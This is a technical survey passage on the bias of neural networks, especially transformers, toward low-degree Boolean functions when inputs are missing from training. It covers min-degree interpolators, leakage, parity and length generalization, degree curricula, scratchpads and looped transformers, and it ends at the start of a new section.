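In most of the experiments so far, researchers drew the training and test strings from the same distribution, so enough examples determine every answer. If training leaves out every input of some kind, more examples of the other kinds don't help, and the network's answers on the missing inputs depend entirely on its inductive bias.

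Abbe and colleagues call this situation generalization on the unseen. They withhold a chosen set of inputs, train a network on all the others until its error is close to zero, and then measure its average error on the withheld set. Since the network has seen every other input, bad luck in sampling can't explain its behavior on the withheld set.

### Three voters

Take MAJORITY on three bits, and suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. At least one of the factors (1 − x₁) and (1 − x₂) is then always zero, and so is their product. Every function of the form

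MAJORITY(x₁, x₂, x₃) + Δ(x) · (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

therefore fits the training data, whatever Δ is. According to Abbe and colleagues, several kinds of network choose the Δ that gives the lowest degree profile. In other words, they learn the min-degree interpolator.

To find it, multiply out (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0. This gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 on all the training inputs, and multiplying by x₃ gives x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃. Putting this into the formula for majority, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, removes the product of three bits:

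(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

This function equals MAJORITY on the six training inputs. On the two withheld inputs, where x₁ = x₂ = −1, the majority is −1 however voter 3 votes, but the function equals 2x₃ − 1. It returns +1 when voter 3 votes +1, which has the wrong sign, and −3 when voter 3 votes −1, which has the right sign but the wrong size.

Both values continue a trend in the training data. When voters 1 and 2 both vote +1, the output is 1. Switching only one of these votes to −1 changes the output by x₃ − 1. In the min-degree interpolator, switching both changes the output by twice as much, giving 1 + 2(x₃ − 1) = 2x₃ − 1. A preference for low degree amounts to assuming that the effects of different bits add up, unless the training data show that the bits interact.

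There is always exactly one min-degree interpolator. If two different functions both had the lowest profile, their average would also fit the training data. On the largest products where their coefficients differ, the two sets of coefficients would have the same sum of squares, so their average would have a smaller one. The average would then have an even lower profile, which is a contradiction. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training and the target is x₁ + x₂, then 2x₁ also fits and has the same degree. But 2x₁ has a weight of 4 on single bits and x₁ + x₂ has a weight of 2, so the min-degree interpolator divides the weight equally between the two bits.

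### Why random features lead to low degree

The clearest proof concerns the random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. Each hidden unit computes

φ(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where σ is the activation function, and the weights w and the bias b are random normal numbers with variance 1/n. The output is a weighted sum of these features, divided by the square root of their number. When there are many more features than training examples, many settings of the output weights fit the data. Gradient descent that starts with all output weights at zero ends at the setting with the smallest sum of squares, because it never moves the weights in a direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged.

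The function computed in this setting depends on how strongly the random features contain each product of bits. Let v(k) be the average squared coefficient of a product of k bits in a random feature. Like Yang and Salman's μ(k), it depends only on k. By Parseval's theorem, a feature's squared coefficients add up to its average square, which stays bounded as n grows. There are C(n, k) products of k bits, so C(n, k) · v(k) is also bounded, and v(k) is at most of order n^(−k). For suitable activation functions, such as (1 + z)^p with p at least k, v(k) is exactly of that order.

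If the features contain a product only faintly, the output weights have to be large. To get a coefficient c from features whose typical coefficient is √v, a wide network needs output weights whose squares add up to c²/v. The coefficients of two different products are uncorrelated, because reversing the sign of a suitable weight reverses one coefficient and not the other. The costs of the products therefore add up:

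cost = Σ c(S)²/v(|S|), which is of order Σ c(S)² · n^|S|

Adding one bit to a product multiplies its penalty by about n. When n is large, the function that fits the data with the smallest total penalty puts as little weight as possible on the products with the most bits, then on those with the next most, and so on, which is the definition of the min-degree interpolator. Abbe and colleagues prove that the learned function converges to this interpolator as first the number of features and then n go to infinity. They assume that the target depends on a fixed number of bits and that the same bits determine which inputs are missing.

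For finite n, the network keeps part of the higher-degree term, which Abbe and colleagues call leakage. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and the inputs with x₁ = x₂ = −1 are missing. The learned function doesn't use any other bits, since averaging over them would keep the fit and lower the cost. That leaves the functions

α · x₁x₂ + (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where α is the leakage. If v(k) is exactly n^(−k), the cost is α²n² + (1 − α)²(2n + 1), where 2n + 1 comes from two single bits and a constant. It is lowest at

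α = (2n + 1)/(n + 1)²

The leakage α is 0.12 for n = 15 and 0.02 for n = 100. On the missing inputs, where the right answer is +1, the network outputs −3 + 4α, which is about −2.5 for n = 15 and −2.9 for n = 100.

The assumption about v(k) is realistic for the activation function (1 + z)², where v(0), v(1) and v(2) approach 4, 4/n and 4/n² as n grows. The common factor of 4 doesn't move the minimum. With the exact values, the leakage at n = 15 is 0.114 instead of 0.121. But for z², v(1) and v(2) are equal, and the network keeps about two thirds of x₁x₂ however large n is.

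The same calculation works for the parity of k bits when only the inputs with −1 at all k positions are missing. The leakage is then 1 − (n/(n + 1))^k, or about k/n when k is much smaller than n. The preference is therefore strong only if the target depends on a small fraction of the input bits.

ReLU features follow the rule only in part. ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|, and |z| stays the same when z changes sign. If the bias is treated as the weight on an extra input fixed at +1, |z| contains only products of an even number of inputs. A product of three bits can then appear only when multiplied by the extra input, which makes it a product of four. It is therefore exactly as faint as an ordinary product of four bits, so the network is not biased toward three bits over four. It is still biased toward one bit over two, and two over three.

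Abbe and colleagues confirmed this with the target x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆, keeping x₁ at +1 throughout training. With features that used the activation function (1 + z)⁶, the model learned the min-degree interpolator, x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆. With ReLU features, it also learned x₂x₃ in place of x₁x₂x₃, but it learned equal coefficients for x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆.

### Linear networks, where all layers learn

In the random features model, the preference comes from random weights that never change. Abbe and colleagues also studied networks in which training changes every layer, but only for targets that are a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits. If one bit, say x₁, is always +1 in training, a network can produce the constant directly or through x₁, but the min-degree interpolator doesn't use x₁.

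A diagonal linear network outputs a constant b plus the sum of the bits, each multiplied by all L weights in its own chain. Gradient descent changes b in proportion to the error, but it changes a weight in x₁'s chain in proportion to the error times the product of the chain's other L − 1 weights. If all the weights start close to zero, that product is tiny, so b reaches the right value before the chain has grown. The theorem states that for L ≥ 2, small enough initial weights make the final coefficient of x₁ arbitrarily small. With only one weight per bit, b and the weight of x₁ would change identically and each would end up supplying about half of the constant, so the preference for b here comes from depth and small initial weights.

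The same holds for fully connected linear networks with two layers, provided the second layer's weights start larger overall than the first layer's weights and biases. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that it holds for any number of layers. In support, they trained a four-layer network on a linear function of 13 bits. Weights on a bit that never changes behave just like first-layer biases, so the researchers measured how much of the constant came from each layer's biases. As they reduced the initial weights, the contribution of every layer except the last went to zero.

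This preference causes errors when the correct outputs for the missing inputs depend on x₁. If the true coefficient of x₁ is c, the network adds c on those inputs where it should subtract c, so its squared error there is 4c².

### What transformers learned

None of these theorems covers transformers, so Abbe and colleagues tested transformers experimentally. They used 12-layer encoders and 15-bit strings, which were short enough that they could train on every string outside the withheld set. For each of three targets, they trained ten networks and averaged the coefficients of the learned functions.

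| Target | Missing from training | Min-degree interpolator | Leakage that would minimize average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₁x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 1/3 |
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1/2 |
| The sum of all 15 products of three neighbours, with the bits arranged in a ring | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | The same sum, with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 | 3/4 |

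In all three cases, the transformers learned a function very close to the min-degree interpolator, with coefficients near zero on the products that lower-degree ones could replace. For the first target, the interpolator gives the negative of the right answer on every withheld input, which is half of all strings. For the third, the lower-degree replacement for x₁x₂x₃ equals 7 on the withheld inputs, where x₁x₂x₃ is −1. The squared error is therefore 64 on one eighth of the strings, or 8 averaged over all of them. Abbe and colleagues report 8.14 for the transformers.

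The experiments also distinguish a bias toward low degree from a bias toward low average sensitivity. Average sensitivity is the sum of |S| · c(S)², so one can calculate which function minimizes it while fitting the training data. For x₁x₂, that function is halfway between x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and it returns −1 on the withheld inputs. The last column of the table gives the leakage that minimal average sensitivity predicts for each target. The transformers' leakage was close to zero in all three cases, so minimal average sensitivity doesn't describe what they learned. Hahn and Rofin's theorem about sharpness doesn't explain this result either, because these products contain only two or three bits.

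A bias toward low degree and a bias toward short descriptions also predict different functions for the third target. The target treats all 15 positions alike, so a short program can compute it by going around the ring and adding up the products. Computing the min-degree interpolator takes the same program plus an exception for one of the 15 products. The transformers learned the min-degree interpolator, even though its description is longer.

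In a further experiment with 40 bits, Abbe and colleagues trained networks on 32,768 random strings out of about 800 billion permitted ones. The targets were x₁x₂ and the majority of three bits, and the inputs with x₁ = x₂ = −1 were missing. The transformers again came close to the min-degree interpolator, with a small leakage, so this result doesn't require training on every permitted string. None of the networks recovered the majority function, even though it treats the three bits alike and the min-degree interpolator doesn't.

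Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated several of these tasks with five runs each. Standard transformers answered correctly on none of the withheld inputs for the parity of two bits, about 4 percent for a cyclic target and 60 percent for the majority of three bits, with large differences between runs. The min-degree interpolator would be right on half of the withheld votes in the three-voter example. Accuracy is a weaker test than comparing coefficients, because outputs of −1 and −3 are both wrong when the answer is +1. The outcome also varies among transformers. It changed when Ma and colleagues built in an attention mask designed for the task, and *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a counterexample with the AND of 20 bits.

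### When the missing entry leaves a trace

The rule applies only if the training data leave the answer open. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of 101 binary cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In one version, a cell's next value is the parity of the cell and its two neighbours. Gray chose one of the eight patterns these three cells can form and ignored the model's output wherever that pattern occurred, so training never directly showed or corrected the answer for it.

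A preference for low degree would give the wrong answer here. For the parity of three bits with one pattern missing, the min-degree interpolator returns +7 where the answer is −1, or −7 where it is +1. Gray proves that methods based on similarity, including nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors, also fail, because every pattern that differs from the missing one in a single cell has the opposite label.

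But Gray's transformers predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value at a missing pattern then causes errors in later rows, at positions that training does correct. With this indirect signal, 8 of 80 runs found the missing entry within 50 passes through the data. When Gray trained longer on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In another automaton, with 8 of 32 patterns missing, all ten runs succeeded with four steps and none succeeded with single steps. Single-step accuracy on the missing patterns was 63.1 percent, about what a constant answer would give.

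Gray also found that one step leaves the missing outputs completely undetermined, whereas two steps determine them uniquely. In the successful runs, then, only one rule fitted everything the model had to predict, so there was no lower-degree alternative that fitted equally well. The result shows that transformers can overcome a preference for low degree when the evidence against it is indirect, but not that they learn parity when a simpler function fits equally well.

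### Inputs with more than two values

Suppose a network is trained to multiply two whole numbers, but at least one of them is 1 in every training example. Then (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 0, so x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, as with the bits. A network that learned the min-degree interpolator, x₁ + x₂ − 1, would output 6 for 3 × 4.

In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) proved that a random features model learns the lowest-degree function that fits its training data, for any real-valued inputs, if the random weights are extremely small and the activation function is a polynomial with no zero coefficients. Small random weights make the activation's input z small, so z² is much smaller than z, and the model needs very large trained weights to represent products of many inputs.

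With weights of the usual size, whether random features learn the min-degree interpolator depends on how the inputs are encoded. They do when the inputs are points spaced evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane, such as +1 and −1. With ordinary whole numbers, they can fail even when the target is always 1. In one example with that target, the first input is also always 1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is the constant 1, but random features with the activation function (1 + z)² converge to 0.4x₁ + 0.6 as the number of inputs grows. For inputs of ±1, the coefficient of x₁ would shrink to zero. Pushkin and colleagues also trained transformers on whole numbers, and only some learned a function of minimal degree, so the evidence for the rule is strongest for binary inputs.

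### Why PARITY fails on longer strings

Neural networks often fail on inputs longer than those in their training data. Abbe and colleagues study a version of this problem in which all strings have the same number of positions, but the training strings contain at most r entries of −1. A short string can be treated as a long one with +1 in all the unused positions, which leaves the parity unchanged.

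Among any r + 1 positions in a training string, at least one holds +1, so the product of the r + 1 factors (xᵢ − 1) is zero. Expanding this product lets us write any product of r + 1 bits in terms of products of fewer bits. Repeating this step reduces every function to one of degree at most r that gives the same outputs on all the training strings. There is only one such function, because there are exactly as many products of at most r bits as there are training strings, so it is the min-degree interpolator.

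For PARITY, the substitute depends only on s, the number of −1s in the string:

1 − 2·C(s, 1) + 4·C(s, 2) − … + (−2)^r · C(s, r)

If the sum ran to s, it would equal (1 − 2)^s = (−1)^s, which is PARITY. For strings with at most r entries of −1, the terms beyond r are zero, so the substitute is correct. For strings with more, it omits the terms from r + 1 to s. With r = 2, the substitute is 1 − 4s + 2s², which matches PARITY for s = 0, 1 and 2, giving 1, −1 and 1. For s = 3, 4 and 5 it gives 7, 17 and 31, where PARITY is −1, 1 and −1.

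A polynomial of degree r crosses zero at most r times, and this one makes all r crossings between s = 0 and s = r. It therefore returns the same sign for all longer strings with s > r, which is right for only every other value of s.

The sizes are even further off. For the parity of k bits, the constant term of the substitute is C(k − 1, r), apart from its sign, whereas PARITY has no constant term. The average squared error over all strings is therefore greater than

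C(k − 1, r)²

(The last line of the published proof has r + 1 here instead of r.) For 15 bits and r = 6, this is 3,003², or about 9 million. A network that returned 0 for every string would have an error of 1.

These figures describe the min-degree interpolator, so they apply to a trained network only if it learns that interpolator. The theorem about random features doesn't apply, because PARITY depends on every bit rather than on a small fixed number of them. To test the assumption, Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers on PARITY of 15 bits, with r between 6 and 10, and once on all strings. As r decreased, the network put less weight on the product of all 15 bits and more on products of only a few bits.

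The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is gradual, whereas the min-degree interpolator puts no weight on the full product for any r below 15. Even at r = 10, where the training data contain 94 percent of all strings, the rule gives the full product zero weight. This kind of network evidently follows the rule only loosely. Hahn and Rofin's results on sharpness also predict failures on longer inputs, so the theory isn't the only explanation for them.

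### Which products count as low-degree

Training on short inputs can also mean that the later positions never vary. In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider strings in which only the first few bits vary during training and the rest are always +1. The min-degree interpolator replaces each constant bit with 1, so it fails for every target that depends on any of those bits. A random features model fails for the same targets in the limit. They also prove that if two targets agree on all the short inputs, the total error over all functions that fit those inputs is the same for both (a "no free lunch" theorem).

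A different architecture brings a different preference. Suppose the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ is always +1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is 4x₁ + 3, which is wrong when x₂ is −1. Now suppose the model receives only the combination u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ and can compute only functions of the form a + bu. The two training inputs then force a = 0 and b = 5, and 5u is exactly 4x₁ + 3x₂. (The example in the paper omits the constant 3 and gives the model a second combination, 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. With both combinations available, 4x₁ + 3 fits again and has less weight on its terms of degree 1, so the model would still choose it.)

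Chen and colleagues apply this idea to how transformers encode positions. Their simplified attention model outputs a weighted sum of the bits up to the last −1, and the position of that −1 represents the string's length. With absolute position embeddings, the model has a separate weight for each combination of bit position and string length. The weights for lengths beyond those in training never affect the training error, so training that starts from very small values leaves them at zero. The model therefore can't generalize to targets that need those weights to be nonzero.

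With relative position embeddings, the weight depends only on the distance between the bit and the end of the string, so a weight learned for neighbouring positions in short strings also applies to neighbouring positions in long ones. The model generalizes to longer strings if and only if every distance the target uses appears in the training data. Both versions minimize a degree profile, but with different sets of building blocks. Degree in the Fourier-Walsh expansion is the special case where the building blocks are products of individual bits.

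A learner that preferred short descriptions would treat longer inputs quite differently. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) analyses a learner that always picks the function with the shortest description, under a fixed encoding, among those that fit the training data. Suppose the data contain every input up to a certain length. If two functions with descriptions no longer than the target's agree on all those inputs, no algorithm is guaranteed to pick the right one. Once the training inputs are long enough to tell all such functions apart, the shortest-description learner finds the target and is therefore correct on inputs of every length.

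PARITY has a very short program in most languages, so such a learner would have few competing programs to rule out and could succeed after seeing fairly short strings. The paper studies this learner to set aside the complicated dynamics of gradient descent, and doesn't claim that transformers work this way. Finding the shortest description is computationally intractable for general classes of functions.

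## What weakens, removes or redirects the preference for low degree?

Encoder transformers follow the min-degree rule closely when strings are long and only a few bits matter. Networks may follow it only loosely or not at all with other architectures, shorter strings, different training data or extra steps before the answer. Leakage, the share of the high-degree term that a network keeps, measures how far it departs from the rule.

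### Other architectures and learning rates

Abbe and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on the three 15-bit targets where encoder transformers had come very close to the min-degree interpolator. One was a fully connected network with four hidden layers. The other was a mean-field network, which has one wide hidden layer and averages the outputs of its units, so training has to move the hidden weights a long way. On all three targets, both networks learned a mixture of the high-degree products and their lower-degree replacements. Both were still biased towards low degree, but less strongly than the transformers.

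Large learning rates can increase this leakage, so the network's outputs on inputs missing from the training set can depend on the learning rate as well as the data.

### Causal attention

Abbe and colleagues also added causal masking to their encoder, so that no position could use later ones, and removed its position embeddings. Kazemnejad and colleagues had earlier shown that such a model can still recover positions from the causal mask and sometimes performs better on longer inputs.

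The strings had 16 bits and the target was the product of two of them, one of which was always +1 in training. If xᵢ is the constant bit and xⱼ the other, the networks could fit the data with any function of the form

(1 − α) · xⱼ + α · xᵢxⱼ

where α is the leakage. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Bits in the target | Constant bit | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
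|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 and 14 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 and 14 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15 and 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

When the leakage α is near 0.5, the network has no preference between a single bit and a product of two, but it still gets the missing inputs wrong. On those inputs, where xᵢ = −1, the correct answer is −xⱼ, but the learned function equals (1 − 2α)xⱼ. This is zero at α = 0.5, and at α = 0.55 it has the right sign but only a tenth of the right size.

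The two large values occur when the constant bit is first or last in the string. Eight placements are too few to establish a pattern, and Abbe and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

Most language models combine causal attention with some encoding of position, so the last column is the better guide to them. It suggests that they would usually prefer the lower degree, though how strongly may depend on where the relevant symbols are. This evidence is indirect because the networks in the table were small and learned to return one number for a fixed-length string, whereas language models learn to predict the next symbol in texts of varying length.

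### When nearly every bit matters

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a different rule, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. RASP-L programs have no loops or branches. Each line applies an operation to every position separately or imitates one attention step, and compiles into at most one transformer layer. The programs can compare positions and move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with them. The rule uses a version of description length that replaces the universal computer with a language suited to transformers.

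The RASP-L conjecture predicts that a transformer will handle strings longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. In experiments, transformers handled longer strings on four tasks with short programs: counting, sorting, copying distinct symbols and finding the most frequent symbol. They failed to do so on addition, copying repeated symbols and parity, for which the researchers could find no short program. On parity, accuracy fell to chance on strings five symbols longer than the training strings.

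Zhou and colleagues also found a task where their rule and the min-degree rule disagree. The target was the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 only if all the bits are 1. In training, half the strings were all 1s, and the rest had a single 0, always among the first 15 bits. The min-degree interpolator for these data is 1 minus the number of 0s among the first 15 bits. It ignores the last five bits, so it wrongly returns 1 when the only 0 is among them. The trained transformer made no errors on such strings. Zhou and colleagues explain that one line of RASP-L can search the whole string for a 0, and a program that ignored the last five bits would be longer.

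However, this test can't show that the transformer learned AND. The function "1 minus the number of 0s in the whole string" has degree 1 and would also have scored 100 percent, since no string contained more than one 0. The result does show that the transformer didn't ignore the constant bits.

Abbe and colleagues replied that such results are boundary cases, in which the string has few or no irrelevant bits. To test this, they trained encoders on the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ with x₁ always +1, and varied the string length. On four-bit strings, the encoders almost recovered the full product. On slightly longer strings, the product's coefficient fell rapidly, and the encoders learned x₂x₃x₄ instead. For the product x₁x₂ with the inputs x₁ = x₂ = −1 missing, the encoders preferred the lower degree even on short strings.

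The number of irrelevant bits can't be the only factor, because transformers also learned the min-degree interpolator for the sum of 15 products around a ring, which depends on every bit. Abbe and colleagues point out that its degree is only 3 and that only three bits determine which inputs are missing, both small compared with 15.

A preference for symmetric functions, which treat all positions alike, could also explain these results. AND and the product of all four bits are symmetric, while their min-degree interpolators treat the constant bits differently from the others. For x₁x₂ on two-bit strings, both the target and the interpolator x₁ + x₂ − 1 are symmetric, so this preference wouldn't favour either. When a string contains irrelevant bits, neither function is symmetric, and the preference for low degree can determine which one the network learns. None of these experiments distinguishes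 this explanation from a preference for short programs.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn: a large transformer with random weights would probably mix many computations together chaotically before it found a useful one. The paper's theory predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn the parity of all the bits, which has no short RASP-L program, but not the parity of a hidden subset.

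A learner that always picks the shortest program also needs long enough training strings. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* proves that for the simplest class of C-RASP programs, strings of length proportional to T² are enough, where T is the precision of the program's parameters. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows with an example that the necessary length can still be exponential in the size of the program. A program that checks whether a string is exactly a million copies of the letter a needs only about 20 bits to store the number, but on all shorter strings it gives the same answers as a program that rejects every string.

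### Adding a symmetry penalty

Researchers can build what they know about the target into training. Abbe and colleagues did this for the sum of 15 products around a ring, where transformers had replaced x₁x₂x₃ with lower-degree terms. They added a penalty to the training objective based on the average squared difference between the network's outputs for a random string and for the same string with its bits shuffled, which they estimated at each training step from 256 strings and one random reordering. With this penalty, the transformers mostly recovered x₁x₂x₃, and their average squared error fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

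The penalty is above zero even for the target, because rotating the ring leaves the target unchanged but most other reorderings don't. Calculated from the Fourier-Walsh expansion, the penalty is about 29 for the target and 38 for the min-degree interpolator, so it favours the target. But both values are very close to twice the function's output variance (15 and 20 respectively), because a shuffled copy of either function has little in common with the original. A penalty on output variance would therefore have ranked the two functions the same way. So the experiment shows that an extra term in the training objective can overcome the preference for low degree, but it doesn't show that symmetry was responsible.

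### Training on strings with few −1s first

Researchers can also use the preference for low degree to teach a network a high-degree function. In Abbe and colleagues' degree curriculum, the network first trains only on strings with few entries of −1. When its training error falls below a threshold, the curriculum raises the limit on −1 entries and training continues on the larger set of strings.

On strings with at most one −1, the min-degree interpolator of PARITY is

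x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)

This function has degree 1, so it is easy to learn, and it contains every bit that matters. Raising the limit to two adds products of two bits, raising it to three adds products of three, and so on up to the full product. At each stage, the network only has to add one or a few bits to products it has already learned.

Abbe and colleagues tested the curriculum on fully connected networks. For 16-bit PARITY, they raised the limit in steps of four, and the networks needed fewer examples than with ordinary training. For 30-bit PARITY, they raised it in steps of one, and the networks learned the function, while ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples.

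The algorithm selects its strings from a fixed training set, so it has very little data for the early stages. Among 100,000 random 30-bit strings, only about three have four or fewer −1s, and about 800 have eight or fewer, so most of the benefit must come from later stages. Abbe and colleagues expect better results if the learner can request strings with a given number of −1s.

Adding a few examples of a kind missing from the training data can also make a large difference. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier finding by Jelassi and colleagues that adding a tiny share of long sequences to the training data greatly improved performance on them. A model trained only on three-digit additions can fit them while ignoring any digits past the third, but a few five-digit additions rule out that solution.

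### Writing out running parities

A model that writes intermediate steps in a scratchpad can avoid functions of high degree altogether. For PARITY, the steps can be the parities of the first bit, the first two bits, the first three, and so on. For the string 01101 these are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the last one is the answer. In the ±1 notation, each step follows from the one before:

tᵢ = xᵢ · tᵢ₋₁

Here tᵢ is the parity of the first i bits, and t₀ is +1. Each step multiplies two values, so it has degree 2 and sensitivity 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin proved the general version for finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, so each step's sensitivity has a limit that doesn't depend on the string's length.

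PARITY itself is as sensitive with a scratchpad as without one. Flipping the first bit of the original string still changes every later step and the final answer. But the model never has to compute that dependence in one pass, because it reads the previous parity from the scratchpad as if it were another input.

The preference for low degree then helps the model. In correct training data, tᵢ₋₁ always equals x₁x₂…xᵢ₋₁, so many formulas for the next step fit equally well. Among them are the product of all i bits, the three-way product xᵢ · xᵢ₋₁ · tᵢ₋₂ and the short rule xᵢ · tᵢ₋₁. From the third step on, the short rule is the only product of two values that fits, and no weighted sum of single values fits. The short rule is therefore the min-degree interpolator, and also the rule that works at every length. The same preference that makes a learner fail on PARITY in one pass would lead it to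 choose the right rule for each step.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem puts no significant lower bound on sharpness when each step has sensitivity 2, but that alone doesn't guarantee a flat solution. To check, they trained an encoder-decoder transformer to write the running parities. Its sharpness rose little with length and was still low at around 300 bits. For encoders that computed PARITY in one pass, sharpness was close to 1 at 30 bits.

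Lintilhac and Shaikh compared upper bounds on the error for new inputs with and without written steps. With n steps, the bound is n times the bound for learning a product of two bits, because an error at any step can spoil the answer. Without steps, the bound grows exponentially with n. The exponent includes a sharpness term proportional to the cube of the degree, and that cube is 8 for a product of two bits and 8,000 for PARITY of 20 bits. Because both are upper bounds, the comparison doesn't prove that learning in one pass is worse. It also relies on the same assumption about small weights and low sharpness as their other guarantee.

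Zhou and colleagues tested whether writing out intermediate steps helps a model on strings longer than those in training. They put a different label before each bit. The model had to write a plus sign, then the label of each 1 followed by a sign showing whether the number of 1s so far was even (+) or odd (−). For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 with labels a to e, the correct output is +, c, −, d, +. When the training strings had up to 40 bits, all 20 runs were perfect on strings of 50 bits. Some runs succeeded after training on strings of at most 30 bits.

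Intermediate steps help only when each one is easier than the original task, and they can otherwise make it harder. On the task of finding the most frequent symbol, an intuitive scratchpad slowed training and lowered the accuracy of the final answer on longer strings. A short RASP-L program can solve this task directly, but writing the scratchpad requires a longer one.

Chen and colleagues describe the benefit in similar terms for addition. Without steps, each position in the problem holds two digits, one from each number. Writing the answer digit by digit adds a third entry to each position, blank until the model fills it in. The model still has to generalize over the same number of positions, but the rule for the next digit becomes simpler.

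### Finding hidden bits one pair at a time

Steps can also make it much easier to find the relevant bits in the parity of a hidden subset, if the training data include the correct intermediate results.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, multiplied the k hidden bits in pairs, then multiplied the resulting products in pairs, and so on until one value was left. For 32 hidden bits, this takes 31 products in five rounds. They trained a one-layer transformer to produce each product in turn, giving it the correct earlier products during training (teacher forcing).

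Initially, the attention head gives equal weight to all earlier values. The gradient for each attention weight depends on how well products of two earlier values match the label of the current step. The correct pair's product matches the label in every example, while other pairs' products match about half the time, so the contributions of those other pairs nearly cancel. With somewhat more than n² examples for strings of n bits, one large gradient step moves the attention almost entirely to the correct pair. The head then averages the two values, which gives ±1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. A fixed function turns this average into their product.

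The intermediate labels shrink the search. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, but with a label for each product, the learner only has to find one pair at a time, among at most 4,371 candidates.

Kim and Suzuki also proved that learning is slow without these labels when k is a fixed fraction of n. If the training set is exponentially large and an adversary can choose small errors in the gradients, no learner that relies on those gradients succeeds in a polynomial number of steps. They proved a weaker limit for smaller training sets. The positive result depends on a favourable design, in which the attention scores depend only on position and the fixed function is made for multiplying pairs.

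In experiments with 64-bit strings and 100,000 examples, the model with teacher forcing solved the task for 32 hidden bits. Without teacher forcing, a model had to build on its own earlier outputs, and errors accumulated. It got better at the intermediate products but never at the final answer. It succeeded when the researchers added a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were working.

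A fourth model could perform the same sequence of steps, but its training objective included only the final answer. It failed completely, with outputs that stayed near zero for every string. Being able to perform intermediate steps was therefore not enough to learn hidden parities.

### Looped and recurrent networks

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer inputs without outputting intermediate steps. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a version for PARITY that follows earlier work by Fan and colleagues. It runs one shared layer n times on a string of n bits. It is trained on strings of 1 to 20 bits, with a loss based only on the answer after the last loop. The survey in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that looped transformers, including Fan and colleagues', generalize well to longer inputs when the number of loops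 grows with input length.

In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), most versions of a looped transformer computed the parity of strings of 1 to 40 bits with near-perfect accuracy, but the ordinary causal transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained failed on strings of 8 bits.

The looped models had no labels for partial parities, and neither did Kim and Suzuki's unsuccessful model. The looped models may have succeeded because they trained on a mixture of lengths. A one-bit string gets its answer after one loop, a two-bit string after two, and so on, so the short strings provide much of the information that intermediate labels would. They also create a progression from easy to hard, as in the degree curriculum. In addition, the looped models did not have to find a hidden subset.

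A looped transformer can keep using a learned step beyond the training length. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined models that start from one entry in a network of facts and follow a chain of relations to another. The models stored the current entry at a fixed position and attended to the next relation with each loop. They were trained on chains of up to 12 relations, but this attention pattern continued to the end of chains of 15.

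Hahn and Rofin's theorems don't rule out a looped transformer learning PARITY, because they assume a fixed number of layers. With n loops, the model in effect has n layers, and a small influence from each bit can survive or grow from one loop to the next. The same holds for recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which learn PARITY easily.

A scratchpad can leave the transformer and its preference for low degree unchanged and change only the function it has to compute at each step. Looping changes the architecture, and therefore which complete functions are easy to reach. The preference within a single loop may still be for a low-degree rule, such as multiplying the stored parity by the next bit, but repeating that rule n times produces a function of degree n. The preference over complete functions then shifts towards those that can be built by repeating a simple rule.

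PARITY is such a function because the same rule applies at every position. The parity of a hidden subset needs a rule that also specifies which positions count, and a looped model still has to find those positions.

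## When does a preference for insensitive functions help, and when does it harm?

A preference for insensitive functions helps when the target function is also insensitive. To test whether this holds for text and images, researchers first needed a substitute for flipping a bit.

### Replacing words

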